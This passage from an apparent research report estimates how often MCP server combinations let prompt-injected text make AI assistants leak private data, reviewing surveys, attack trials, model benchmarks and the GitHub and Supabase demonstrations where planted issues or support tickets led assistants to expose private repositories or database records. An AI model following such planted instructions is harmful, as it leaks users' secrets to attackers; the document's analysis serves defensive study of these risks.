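For three or more servers, Pynt's estimates almost exactly follow 1 − 0.78^k, where k is the number of servers. That formula would be right if each server had an independent 22% chance of making the setup high-risk, but Pynt's own figure for one server is 9%. A randomly chosen pair of servers has a 22% chance of being high-risk, so Pynt may have used that figure as if it applied to a single server. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the 36%.

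People don't choose servers at random, but that can't explain the difference by itself. If 13% of the servers in two-server setups take untrusted input, at most 26% of those setups can contain one, however people pair them. For Pynt's figure of 36% to be right, at least 18% of the servers would have to take untrusted input. With a 13% share, the limit is 39% for setups of three servers and 65% for setups of five, both below Pynt's estimates.

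According to its press release, Pynt examined each of the 281 setups for the two traits. The release doesn't mention a separate sample of larger systems, but it does describe 52% of three-server systems as "found to be at high risk", which could mean that Pynt counted real multi-server systems. In that case, the estimates could be right if untrusted inputs were unusually common in those systems.

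On his download page, Yosef argues that the core problem is the combination of many plugins rather than any single one. Pynt's figures only partly support this. Of randomly chosen sets of three servers, 25% contain at least one that is high-risk by itself (1 − 0.91³). Combinations of servers that are not individually high-risk account for only about nine percentage points of the 33%.

VentureBeat reported that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation". Pynt encouraged this reading, since its *State of MCP Security* also gives 92% as the "exploitation risk". Yosef's download page labels the same number "High-risk", which is the only one of the two labels that fits, because the number is the share of setups that have two traits.

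The share of setups exploited in a year can be much lower than the share that are high-risk. In a hypothetical example, 92 of 100 ten-server setups are high-risk, planted text reaches ten of those in a year, and the attack works on three, so 3% of all the setups are exploited that year. The risk also depends on how the model handles data from several servers. *MCPHunt* (2026) reports that data crossed a boundary against policy at rates from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models.

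Pynt's estimates rise more slowly as the number of servers grows. The second server adds 27 percentage points, but between five and ten servers, each one adds about four. This contradicts VentureBeat's statement that the threat "compounds exponentially" with each plugin.

### The leak combination in a random set

Zhao and colleagues did not estimate how often a set of servers has all three capabilities, but their counts are enough to calculate it. The calculation uses the totals of 128 ingestion, 155 private-data and 96 outbound servers, and the overlaps between these groups. Two servers have only ingestion and private-data tools, three have only private-data and outbound tools, two have only ingestion and outbound tools, and two have all three.

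The method is inclusion–exclusion, as in the test of Pynt's curve, but with three traits instead of two. It needs the number of servers that lack each capability or group of capabilities:

| Capability lacking | Servers |
|---|---|
| Ingestion | 1,232 |
| Private-data | 1,205 |
| Outbound | 1,264 |
| Ingestion and private-data | 1,081 |
| Private-data and outbound | 1,114 |
| Ingestion and outbound | 1,140 |
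| All three | 992 |

Dividing each number by 1,360 and raising the result to the power k gives the chance that all k servers in a random set lack that capability or group. The calculation for ten servers has four steps:

1. Start with all sets, which is 1.
2. Subtract the sets without ingestion, those without private-data access and those without an outbound capability: 0.372 + 0.298 + 0.481 = 1.151.
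3. Add back the sets that lack two capabilities, because step 2 subtracted them twice: 0.101 + 0.136 + 0.171 = 0.408.
4. Subtract the sets that lack all three (0.043), because step 2 subtracted them three times and step 3 added them back three times.

The result is 1 − 1.151 + 0.408 − 0.043 = 0.214, so about 21% of random ten-server sets have the leak combination. The same steps give 0.15% for one server, 1.1% for three, 4.4% for five and 60% for twenty. Including the two servers missing from the paper's list of overlaps would change these results by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

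Nearly all of the increase comes from servers that could not leak data alone. The two servers that could would appear in only 1.5% of random ten-server sets. In this respect the census supports Yosef's argument about combinations better than Pynt's own data do, because so few servers in the census have more than one capability.

Errors in the labels have a large effect on these results because a set needs three separate capabilities. If missing tokens led the census to find only half the servers in every group, including the overlaps, the corrected five-server result would be 20% instead of 4.4%.

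Broader definitions can change the result even more. The security company Reco examined 500 servers from npm, a directory of JavaScript packages. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, 82% let tools read and write local files, and 73% supported outbound network calls. If these shares replaced the census's shares for private-data and outbound tools, 23% to 26% of random three-server sets would qualify, compared with 1.1%. But many network calls can't be used to send a stolen file to an attacker.

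### Built-in tools and deliberate choices

The calculation so far assumes that MCP servers supply every capability, but a host's built-in tools can supply some of them. If the host can read local files, the servers need to supply only the ingestion and outbound capabilities. If it can also read web pages, one server with an outbound capability completes the combination.

| Servers chosen at random | Servers alone | With a host that reads files | With a host that reads files and web pages |
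|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| 10 | 21% | 32% | 52% |
| 20 | 60% | 66% | 77% |

These values, also derived from the census counts, show that for someone with a few servers, the choice of host can matter more than adding several more. Under Willison's broader definition of outbound, a host that reads both files and web pages has the full combination before the user installs any servers.

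People also tend to choose servers that do different jobs. In the census, 24% of information retrieval servers have an ingestion tool, 29% of development and testing servers have a private-data tool, and 37% of communication and email servers have an outbound tool. A user who picks one server at random from each of these categories has at least a 2.5% chance of getting the leak combination, more than double the 1.1% chance for three servers picked at random from any category.

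The chance can be much higher with well-known servers. Zhao and colleagues describe a web fetcher, a file server and a Gmail server as a typical office configuration. Anyone who connects all three has the combination, unless they disable some of the tools. However, they base this description on how popular each server is, and have no count of people who use all three together.

Disabling tools lowers the risk. Li and Gao describe hosts that list every tool on every server with a switch beside it, so a user can keep an email server's reading tool and turn off its sending tool. If users turned off the outbound tools on half of the servers that have them, the five-server result would fall from 4.4% to 2.3%. Pynt advises users to enable only the servers and tools they are using.

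Some hosts also let the user choose which tools run automatically. The other tools stay available, so this doesn't change the calculation, but the user can refuse before one of them runs.

### Data on the servers people install

None of the available surveys of real installations reports how many users have the leak combination. Several report how many servers people have, and the numbers are small. Snyk found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, a post by nhi-mgmt-group, cites an estimate by the company Clutch Security that 15.28% of employees in an average large organisation run MCP servers, with about two each.

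Pluto Security's *The MCP Debrief* uses 2026 data from the company's customers' computers. The median computer with MCP had three servers, and the median organisation had 288 different ones. We can't use 288 as k in the formula, because an organisation's servers are spread over many employees, and planted text can only trigger the tools available to the host that reads it. Even the three servers on one computer may belong to different hosts, such as a chat program and a code editor.

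For three servers, the census counts give a risk of between 1.1% and 20%, depending on the host. The results for ten and twenty servers apply to unusually heavy users, and the median doesn't show how many such users there are.

Pluto also has figures on what the installed servers do, which come closer to the leak pattern:

- 82% of installations take in text that someone else wrote.
- 97% send data off the machine.
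- 31% reach code or data.

Because these shares count installations, they describe use better than the census does. The three shares add up to 210%, so at least 10% of installations have all three properties. At most 31% do, since no more than that reach code or data.

If a user's three servers were drawn at random from Pluto's installations, the chance that at least one reached code or data would be 1 − 0.69³, or 67%. Almost every such set would also take in outside text and send data out, so about 67% would have all three properties.

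Pluto's definition of sending data explains much of the gap between its result and the census's 1.1%. The definition includes any server that runs elsewhere, because that server receives data from the user's machine, even if no attacker could read it. If only 7.1% of installations could send text to an attacker, which is the outbound share in the census, at most 20% of the three-server sets could have the leak combination. Pluto sells software for finding and controlling MCP servers, and its customers may not be typical of other companies.

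Researchers can examine sets of servers directly in public configuration files. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,200 server entries from such files in code repositories and matched 5,975 of them (65%) to known server projects. The dataset also contains tool descriptions for many servers, so a researcher could label the tools and count the combinations in each repository that could leak data. The paper lists which servers appear together as a question for future research.

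A count from their data would still have gaps. An unmatched server may supply the one capability a set of servers otherwise lacks, and nobody has checked how many of the matches are correct. The files also list the servers a project configured, which aren't always the ones its developers ran, and omit servers that developers added in their personal settings.

Data Science & Engineering Experts' *We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs* found 998 servers in 463 public files, or 2.2 per file, but the consultancy examined how the servers handled logins, not what their tools could do. Only 163 of the servers (16%) were remote, whereas about two-thirds of installations in Pluto's data did not run on the user's computer. Public files may therefore be a poor guide to the sets of servers that employees use at work.

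Companies could get better data from their own machines. Snyk's *Agent Scan* finds the configurations of hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor on a computer and checks them for toxic flows. A company could run it on every employee's computer, count the sets of servers flagged for a possible leak, and then check by hand which of them had all three capabilities.

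## Attack trials on real combinations of servers

A set of servers with all three capabilities leaks data only if the model follows the planted instructions, and often it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on ten chains of popular tools, and private data reached the intended receiver in 36 of 100 attempts.

### Ten chains in Cursor

The team chose ten tools for each capability, favouring those with many GitHub stars and downloads. It combined them at random into nine chains, each spanning three servers. A tenth chain used three email tools from a single Microsoft 365 server.

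For each chain, the researchers planted instructions where the first tool would find them, connected the servers to Cursor, and made a routine request, such as asking for the contents of a web page. They set Cursor to run every tool without asking for approval, then checked whether the private data had leaked.

| Source of planted text | Private data | Way out | Leaks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
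| Web page (Fetch) | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page (Playwright) | DesktopCommander settings | Notion page | 7 |
| Web page (HAL) | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page (Web Fetcher) | Slack channel history | Instantly email campaign | 4 |
| Email (Gmail) | DesktopCommander's record of tool calls | Issue created through Mcp-Proxy | 3 |
| Email (Microsoft 365) | Mailbox (Microsoft 365) | Email (Microsoft 365) | 3 |
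| Web page (GitMCP) | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| Web page (Firecrawl) | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
| Web page (Web Research) | Database | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page (Bright Data) | Monday.com board | Discogs folder name | 0 |

The planted text entered the model's context in every attempt, so all 64 failures happened after that point. The 36% is therefore the leak rate once an assistant has read the text. It does not account for how likely a user is to come across the text.

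Zhao and colleagues count a chain as successful if it leaked at least once, and nine out of ten chains met this rule. The rule is lenient, because a chain that leaks in only 10% of attempts would still pass 65% of the time.

The differences between chains are too large to be due to chance alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to how closely the tools are related. In the chain that never leaked, the assistant would have had to read a web page, look up work plans and then publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection, which is hard to present as a natural next step.

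The other results fit this explanation less well. The three Microsoft 365 tools all handle email, but they leaked only three times. Linear and Monday.com are both project management services, and the chain that copies from one to the other leaked twice. The paper has no measure of relatedness fixed before the trials. With ten attempts per chain, a chain that leaked twice and one that leaked six times could also have the same true rate. Relatedness may well matter, but these trials are weak evidence that it does.

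Four of the chains end in a shared workspace (Notion, Feishu, Linear or Monday.com). An attacker can read the leaked data there only if they have access to the workspace or the page is public. These chains account for 16 of the 36 leaks, so an outsider might not receive the data from all 36.

The Microsoft 365 chain shows that one ordinary server can be enough for a leak. Its rate of 30% is close to the 37% for the nine chains that used three servers each, so in this small sample, one server that supplied all three capabilities was no more dangerous than three that supplied one each.

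### The same chain with other models and hosts

Zhao and colleagues then tried the chain that had leaked most often (Fetch, local files and Gmail) in five hosts: Cursor, Cline, Cherry Studio, Claude Code and Codex. They used six named models and Cursor's Auto setting, in which Cursor chooses the model. They tested each pairing of host and model five times with each of three versions of the planted text.

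| Model | Attempts | Leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75 | 11 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| Cursor Auto | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 53 | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60 | 45 | 75% |

Every row used the same servers and tools, so a capability count would rate them all as equally exposed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the model and that a given model behaves similarly in different hosts. GPT-4.1 is an exception, as it leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in Codex and three of 60 in other hosts.

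The leak rate also varied with the wording of the planted text, from 19% of attempts for the least successful version to 35% for the most successful.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the first experiment, because all ten chains ran on the Auto setting. Cursor can change the model behind that setting, so nobody can tie the 36% to a particular model or be sure of repeating the test. With GPT-5, the same chains might have leaked rarely or not at all.

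Even if all 75 attempts were independent, zero leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5%. The attempts weren't fully independent, because the researchers reused the same three texts. All six named models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### Fixed texts and persistent attackers

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt between attempts. When Sonnet 4.5 was operating a web browser without extra safeguards, 13.8% of the attacks it encountered succeeded. The setting was different from Zhao and colleagues' file-and-email chain, but the result shows that a model can resist three fixed texts every time and still be vulnerable to others.

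Results from four other models support the same conclusion. *IterInject* (2026) reports that one benchmark's standard attack texts almost never succeeded, while texts refined through repeated trials succeeded in 33% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The study also measures obtaining private data separately from sending it out, and some models still resist the second step. On MiniMax, attacks obtained the data in 75% of cases but got it sent in only 44.5%. On DeepSeek, the figures were 100% and 89.8%.

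Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, worked 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much harder than others, and more attempts of the same kind may never break them.

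Results are much better for at least the strongest newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks came from people trying to break leading models, and the benchmark's makers kept those that worked on several models. The attacks attempt data theft, destruction of data, unwanted payments and other harms.

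| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With only one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison and has an interest in its outcome. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. This difference wouldn't have favoured Claude.

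A model with a low score on this benchmark may still be vulnerable in other uses. Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who had refined their texts over many attempts. In its browser test, professional attackers got ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, they succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios with Opus 5 and in 71 with Mythos 5, although the two models had almost the same benchmark score. In coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. On Opus 5, 0.56% of those attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total.

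*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that tested a wider range of models. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. All 13 failed at least once, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and also met conditions about concealing it, so the rates are lower than they would be for harmful actions alone. However, participants could see the whole conversation, unlike an attacker who plants a forum post.

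None of these 2026 figures is a leak rate for a known set of MCP servers. The closest independent test, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), ran 25 types of attack on nine models through MCP. Attack success rates ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's because the benchmark goes well beyond planted text to include malicious servers and attacks on the network connection, some of which succeed whatever the model does. A model with a high overall attack success rate can therefore still be good at resisting a planted web page.

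One reading of these results is that the capability counts overstate the present risk. Someone who uses a resistant model and comes across one planted post is much safer than their list of servers suggests. At the benchmark's single-attempt rates, a thousand such encounters would produce about two successful attacks on Opus 5 and 31 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the second reading, trials with fixed texts understate what a persistent attacker can do. He doesn't need any particular victim, because one post can reach every assistant that reads the page. He can also practise on his own account with the same model. In the competition, attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Anthropic objects that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how his target is set up and risks detection with every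 attempt.

The evidence favours the first reading for a single encounter with the best current models, but this does not extend to all the models in use. Even within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna fails more than twice as often as Sol within 15 attempts, and two users with identical servers may have chosen different models. A count of the leak combination gives the number of people an attack could affect. The share of them it would affect changes with each new model and attack text.

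### Approval prompts and standing permissions

Zhao and colleagues turned approval off to test the tools and models without a person intervening. With approval on, the host would prompt the user before the assistant opened the private file and again before it sent the email, and the user could stop the leak by refusing either request.

How much approval requests help depends on the user. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of refusing each harmful request, independently of the others. In the Fetch, file and Gmail chain, the user could stop the leak by refusing either the file request or the email request, so the leak rate would fall from 80% to 20%. If the user had set the host to always allow the file tool, only the email request would appear, and the rate would be 40%. The 50% refusal rate is invented, because no real users made these decisions in the trials.

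Some requests are also easier to recognise as suspicious than others. A person who asked about a web page has reason to question why the assistant is asking to open a file of access keys. In the Microsoft 365 chain, a request to list older messages looks like part of an ordinary email task, and only the request to send them stands out.

Zhao and colleagues don't consider approval a reliable defence, because some users turn it off and some software flaws let an attacker bypass the confirmation step. This is a fair warning against relying on approval alone, but their 36% figure still applies only to people who let everything run automatically.

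OX Security tested a case between those two settings, in which the user approves a tool once for all later calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the test used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and access keys, and received it without another prompt.

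Because the server itself was malicious, this attack did not follow the leak pattern that the capability surveys study, and it doesn't show how often a planted post would succeed. But a permission that covers more than the user intended is just as much of a problem with honest servers. If the user has permanently allowed a file reader, planted text can direct the assistant to another file, and the user won't be asked to approve it.

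According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic responded that "always allow" works as documented and that the model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary. A model's resistance to such content can also depend on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Haiku 3.5, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

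Hosts can also let software handle part of the approval. Anthropic's auto mode checks incoming tool results for planted instructions and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the browser test with 129 scenarios, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 3.7% to zero for Opus 5 and from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result but noted that OpenAI had said in December that the problem might never be fully solved. The zero applies only to Anthropic's own software and the attacks in that test. A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5 (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

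## Server categories, downloads and documented cases beyond office software

EchoLeak took place in an office suite, and the chain that leaked most often in Zhao and colleagues' trials ended in Gmail. The team also sorted the 1,360 servers in its census by purpose, which makes it possible to check whether the problem is limited to office software. Language models assigned each server to a category based on its description and documentation, and the team put ambiguous cases to several models. The table shows how many servers in each category have at least one tool that passed a trial.

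| Category | Servers | Ingestion | Private data | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 152 | 36 (23.7%) | 4 (2.6%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| AI-driven utilities | 146 | 8 (5.5%) | 19 (13.0%) | 3 (2.1%) |
| Project management and collaboration | 125 | 7 (5.6%) | 5 (4.0%) | 19 (15.2%) |
| Development and testing | 110 | 10 (9.1%) | 32 (29.1%) | 4 (3.6%) |
| Data processing and analytics | 109 | 2 (1.8%) | 13 (11.9%) | 3 (2.8%) |
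| Documents and knowledge bases | 101 | 9 (8.9%) | 11 (10.9%) | 6 (5.9%) |
| Blockchain and finance | 85 | 13 (15.3%) | 6 (7.1%) | 11 (12.9%) |
| Multimedia processing | 84 | 1 (1.2%) | 10 (11.9%) | 0 |
| Command execution | 71 | 10 (14.1%) | 18 (25.4%) | 4 (5.6%) |
| Cloud services | 62 | 1 (1.6%) | 12 (19.4%) | 6 (9.7%) |
| Security and monitoring | 57 | 4 (7.0%) | 5 (8.8%) | 3 (5.3%) |
| Communication and email | 54 | 3 (5.6%) | 9 (16.7%) | 20 (37.0%) |
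| Social media | 36 | 10 (27.8%) | 0 | 2 (5.6%) |
| Geospatial and transport | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 0 | 0 |

The remaining 140 servers belong to many small categories that the paper groups as "others".

Ingestion is most common among social media servers (27.8%) and information retrieval servers (23.7%), which are built to fetch what other people have written. It is uncertain which of the two ranks higher, because there are only 36 social media servers and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. The mislabelled Hacker News server should probably be counted as ingesting too, which would raise the observed social media rate to 30.6%.

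Private-data access is most common among development and testing servers (29.1%), which routinely open configuration files, logs and project files that may contain passwords or access keys. Outbound tools are most common among communication and email servers (37.0%), because these servers are built to send text to other people.

Of the 14 named categories, 11 (79%) have all three capabilities. Zhao and colleagues write that almost all categories, 90.5%, can cover all three, but that percentage is the share of table cells that aren't zero. The 14 categories and three capabilities make 42 cells, and 38 of them contain at least one server. Multimedia processing has no outbound tool, social media has no private-data tool, and geospatial and transport has neither kind of tool.

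Even the 79% figure is weak evidence about individual servers, because a category qualifies if three different servers in it each supply one capability. The security and monitoring category, for example, qualifies with four ingestion, five private-data and three outbound servers among its 57.

### How much of this is office software

The paper has no category for office software. The three closest categories are communication and email, documents and knowledge bases, and project management and collaboration. Together they contain 280 servers, or 21% of the census.

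| Capability | Servers in the census | Office-like servers | Office-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 128 | 19 | 15% |
| Private data | 155 | 25 | 16% |
| Outbound | 96 | 45 | 47% |

Office-like servers make up a smaller share of the servers with ingestion or private-data access than of all servers, but nearly half of those with an outbound tool. About 16% of office-like servers have an outbound tool, compared with 5% of all other servers. If every server under "others" with one of these capabilities were also office-like, the office-like share would rise to 24% for ingestion, 23% for private-data access and 57% for outbound tools.

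Based on the same counts, picking one server for each capability gives about 1.9 million possible combinations. Of these, 1% consist entirely of office-like servers, 61% mix office-like servers with other kinds, and 38% contain no office-like servers. (The 38% falls to 25% if all the "others" are office-like.) These are shares of possible combinations, not of users. Still, few combinations of published MCP servers would produce a leak that stays inside office software, as EchoLeak did. An office tool is more likely to send out data that came from somewhere else.

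The grouping is rough. For example, Gitee, a code-hosting site, counts as project management, although most people would call it a developer tool. Missing accounts probably affect the results more, because they removed many mail servers from the confirmed counts. If every communication and email server that lost its ingestion or private-data label in the trials were restored, and nothing in any other category, the office-like share would rise to 25% for ingestion and 28% for private data, which would still leave nearly three quarters of the servers with either capability outside the office-like categories.

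Finance deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Blockchain and finance servers rank third for both ingestion and outbound tools, and six of them can read private data. Someone who follows market news through an assistant could therefore encounter a planted instruction that leaks his private data, even if he has connected no office tools.

### What people download

The census counts every server equally, regardless of how many people use it. Zhao and colleagues report that 82 of the 370 servers with a capability (22%) have at least 100 GitHub stars, but a star is more like a bookmark than a record of use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks downloads, which are a closer measure of actual use.

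Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, then added servers from the registry Smithery. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed entries that were not working tools, such as documentation, leaving 19,388 servers from 73,338 candidates. From each server's README, a project's introductory page, the model then extracted a total of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, about 14 times as many as in the census. Nobody ran the tools, so the data relies on their developers' descriptions.

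The model also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Human checkers, who did not see the model's answers, chose the same broad type of work as the model for 78% of servers. To estimate popularity, Stein collected monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the main package directories for JavaScript and Python. Counts were available for 3,854 of the servers, or 20%.

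Software and IT work accounts for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. In a separate breakdown by occupation, office and administrative jobs account for 3% of servers and 2% of downloads.

These figures fit the category table, where development servers are the most common source of private data. But they don't measure the share of use that involves office software, because O\*NET describes jobs rather than programs. For example, a server that controls a web browser may count as an IT tool even when an accountant uses it to read email.

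Download counts also don't measure how often a server is called. Package directories record only that a machine fetched the program, so a developer who installs a server and tries it once adds to the count, while a colleague who uses a stored copy all day does not. The counts miss remote servers, programs that people run straight from source code, and the ready-made connectors in chat programs such as Claude. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

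Software work has a smaller share in Smithery's own usage counts, which include remote servers. Stein gives that share as 80% in the text, but as 65% by server and 75% by tool in an appendix table. Software work is the majority by all of these figures, so the finding that developers are the main users looks sound even if 90% is too high.

Download shares for individual tools depend on the further assumption that each installation of a server means one use of every tool on it. This assumption can be far off. In an example from GitHub (2025), a person who needs only two tools from GitHub's MCP server, one for reading files and one for reading proposed code changes, would load 27 if he enabled the two groups they belong to. Stein's method would give all 27 the same weight.

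Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI another 13 account for 43%. Stein did not label servers by the three capabilities needed for a leak, so we can't tell from the data how much of this use is exposed. Labelling the top 13 npm servers by hand would be a small job, and the result would be more informative for people who install servers from npm than the census figure of 27.2%.

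### Why "action" does not mean "outbound"

Stein sorts tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They make up only 36% of published tools, so they are much more common in the servers people download most.

This growth in action tools overlaps only in part with growth in outbound capability. Sending an email is an action that can also carry data out. Editing a local file, clicking a button or moving a robotic arm is also an action, but does not necessarily deliver text to an attacker. Payment tools are a borderline case. Stein counted 47 servers with such tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. An attacker who takes over a payment can steal money, but learns the user's secrets only if the transfer carries a message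 the attacker can read.

An action tool can also create a new way for data to leave the computer. Zhao and colleagues describe planted text that makes an assistant add a line to a startup file, so that the machine later downloads and runs the attacker's program. That program can then send data out, even though the file tool sent none itself.

The perception category is also a poor proxy for ingestion or private-data access, because it covers both. Stein puts internet search in the same class as queries to an internal database.

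The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer, and this matters more for leaks than the 65% itself. An assistant with a browser can read a stranger's page, open a site where the user is already logged in, and type what it finds there into a public form. Depending on how the user has set it up, one such server can provide every capability a leak requires. General-purpose tools of all types rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period.

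### Two demonstrations: a code host and a database

Researchers have shown the leak through two well-known servers unrelated to email or documents. Each server supplied all three capabilities on its own.

| Capability | GitHub server | Supabase server |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Reads issues that anyone can post on a public project | Reads support tickets that customers write |
| Private data | Reads the user's private projects | Reads other tables in the same database |
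| Outbound | Posts a proposed change on the public project | Writes into a ticket that the customer can see |

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a problem with a public code repository by opening an "issue". Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers opened an issue on the game. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the issue, which complained that the author was "not widely recognized" and told the reader to go through all of the author's repositories. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

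The assistant found the issue, read the private repositories, and submitted a pull request (a proposed change) to the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request named the user's private projects and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user approves without reading or has chosen "always allow". Invariant Labs believes many people choose "always allow", but gives no figure.

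Invariant Labs said the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an assistant to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. This would have stopped the leak because the assistant could not have accessed the private repositories in the same session as the public one.

GitHub changed the server in two steps. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what assistants send to public repositories through the remote version of the server and blocking calls that contain passwords or access keys. This prevents some leaks, but GitHub notes that it won't stop leaks of other data. It would therefore not have blocked the Pacman leak, which exposed a salary.

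In December, GitHub added a filter that removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter helps against text a human reviewer can't see, but the Pacman issue was written in plain English.

A second feature from December, called Lockdown mode, addresses the cause much more directly. When a user turns it on, the server withholds public-repository content written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code directly). This largely removes the ingestion capability, but it also hides much of what a developer wants an assistant to read, because the people who report bugs in a public project are mostly outsiders. When a user proposed such a filter months earlier, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "interesting but crude" for that reason.

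It is less clear whether the mode, as first released, would have stopped the Pacman attack. GitHub's announcement names the tools that read a single issue or pull request, but not the tool that lists issues, which an assistant might use when asked to look through them. GitHub's documentation describes a broader filter that covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. Users still had to switch the mode on when Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried it in August 2026.

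Since December 2025, users have also been able to enable the server's tools individually, so someone who only wants issue summaries can leave out every tool that posts anything.

### The Supabase server

Supabase provides databases for people who build apps, and its MCP server lets an assistant query and change them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. In one of them, an attacker posing as a customer has written instructions for the assistant to copy private records from elsewhere in the database into the support conversation. The assistant does so, and the attacker opens the ticket to read the records.

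Databases of this kind have rules, known as row-level security, that limit which records each customer can see. The rules did not help because the assistant was using the developer's privileged access, which is exempt from them. The customer's records leak whether or not this is called a bypass. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP does not "bypass" the rules, but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case.

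A survey could easily miss this case because a tool that runs database queries looks like a private-data tool from its description. Here it was also an ingestion tool, because customers could write to one of the tables, and an outbound tool, because they could read the replies. If the same server were connected to a database that only staff can use, an outsider could not plant text in it or collect the result. The data processing category in the census has 13 private-data servers, two ingestion servers and three outbound servers. Some of the 13 may well gain the other two capabilities when a user's customers write to the database.

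Supabase has reduced the risk but does not claim to have removed it. The server has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the assistant from writing into the ticket, and users can restrict the server to one project or to certain groups of tools. But a read-only assistant can still read the planted text and fetch the private records, so adding a second server that sends email or posts to a chat would make a leak possible again.

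Supabase also tried to make the model itself more resistant by wrapping query results in a warning not to follow any commands they contain. It tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick, and concluded that such measures lowered the risk but could not eliminate it. Its main advice is to keep assistants away from databases with real customer data. Supabase acknowledges in its post that many people don't work this way, because solo developers who build apps with AI often have only a live database. In September 2025, Supabase was still planning access keys limited to particular tools and data, and a special mode for live databases.

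### From a demonstration to a frequency

Both cases show that ordinary, widely used servers can leak private data without any office software, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose the servers because they suspected a problem, prepared the accounts and wrote the planted text. Invariant Labs presents one successful conversation and doesn't say how many attempts it took, so the success rate is unknown.

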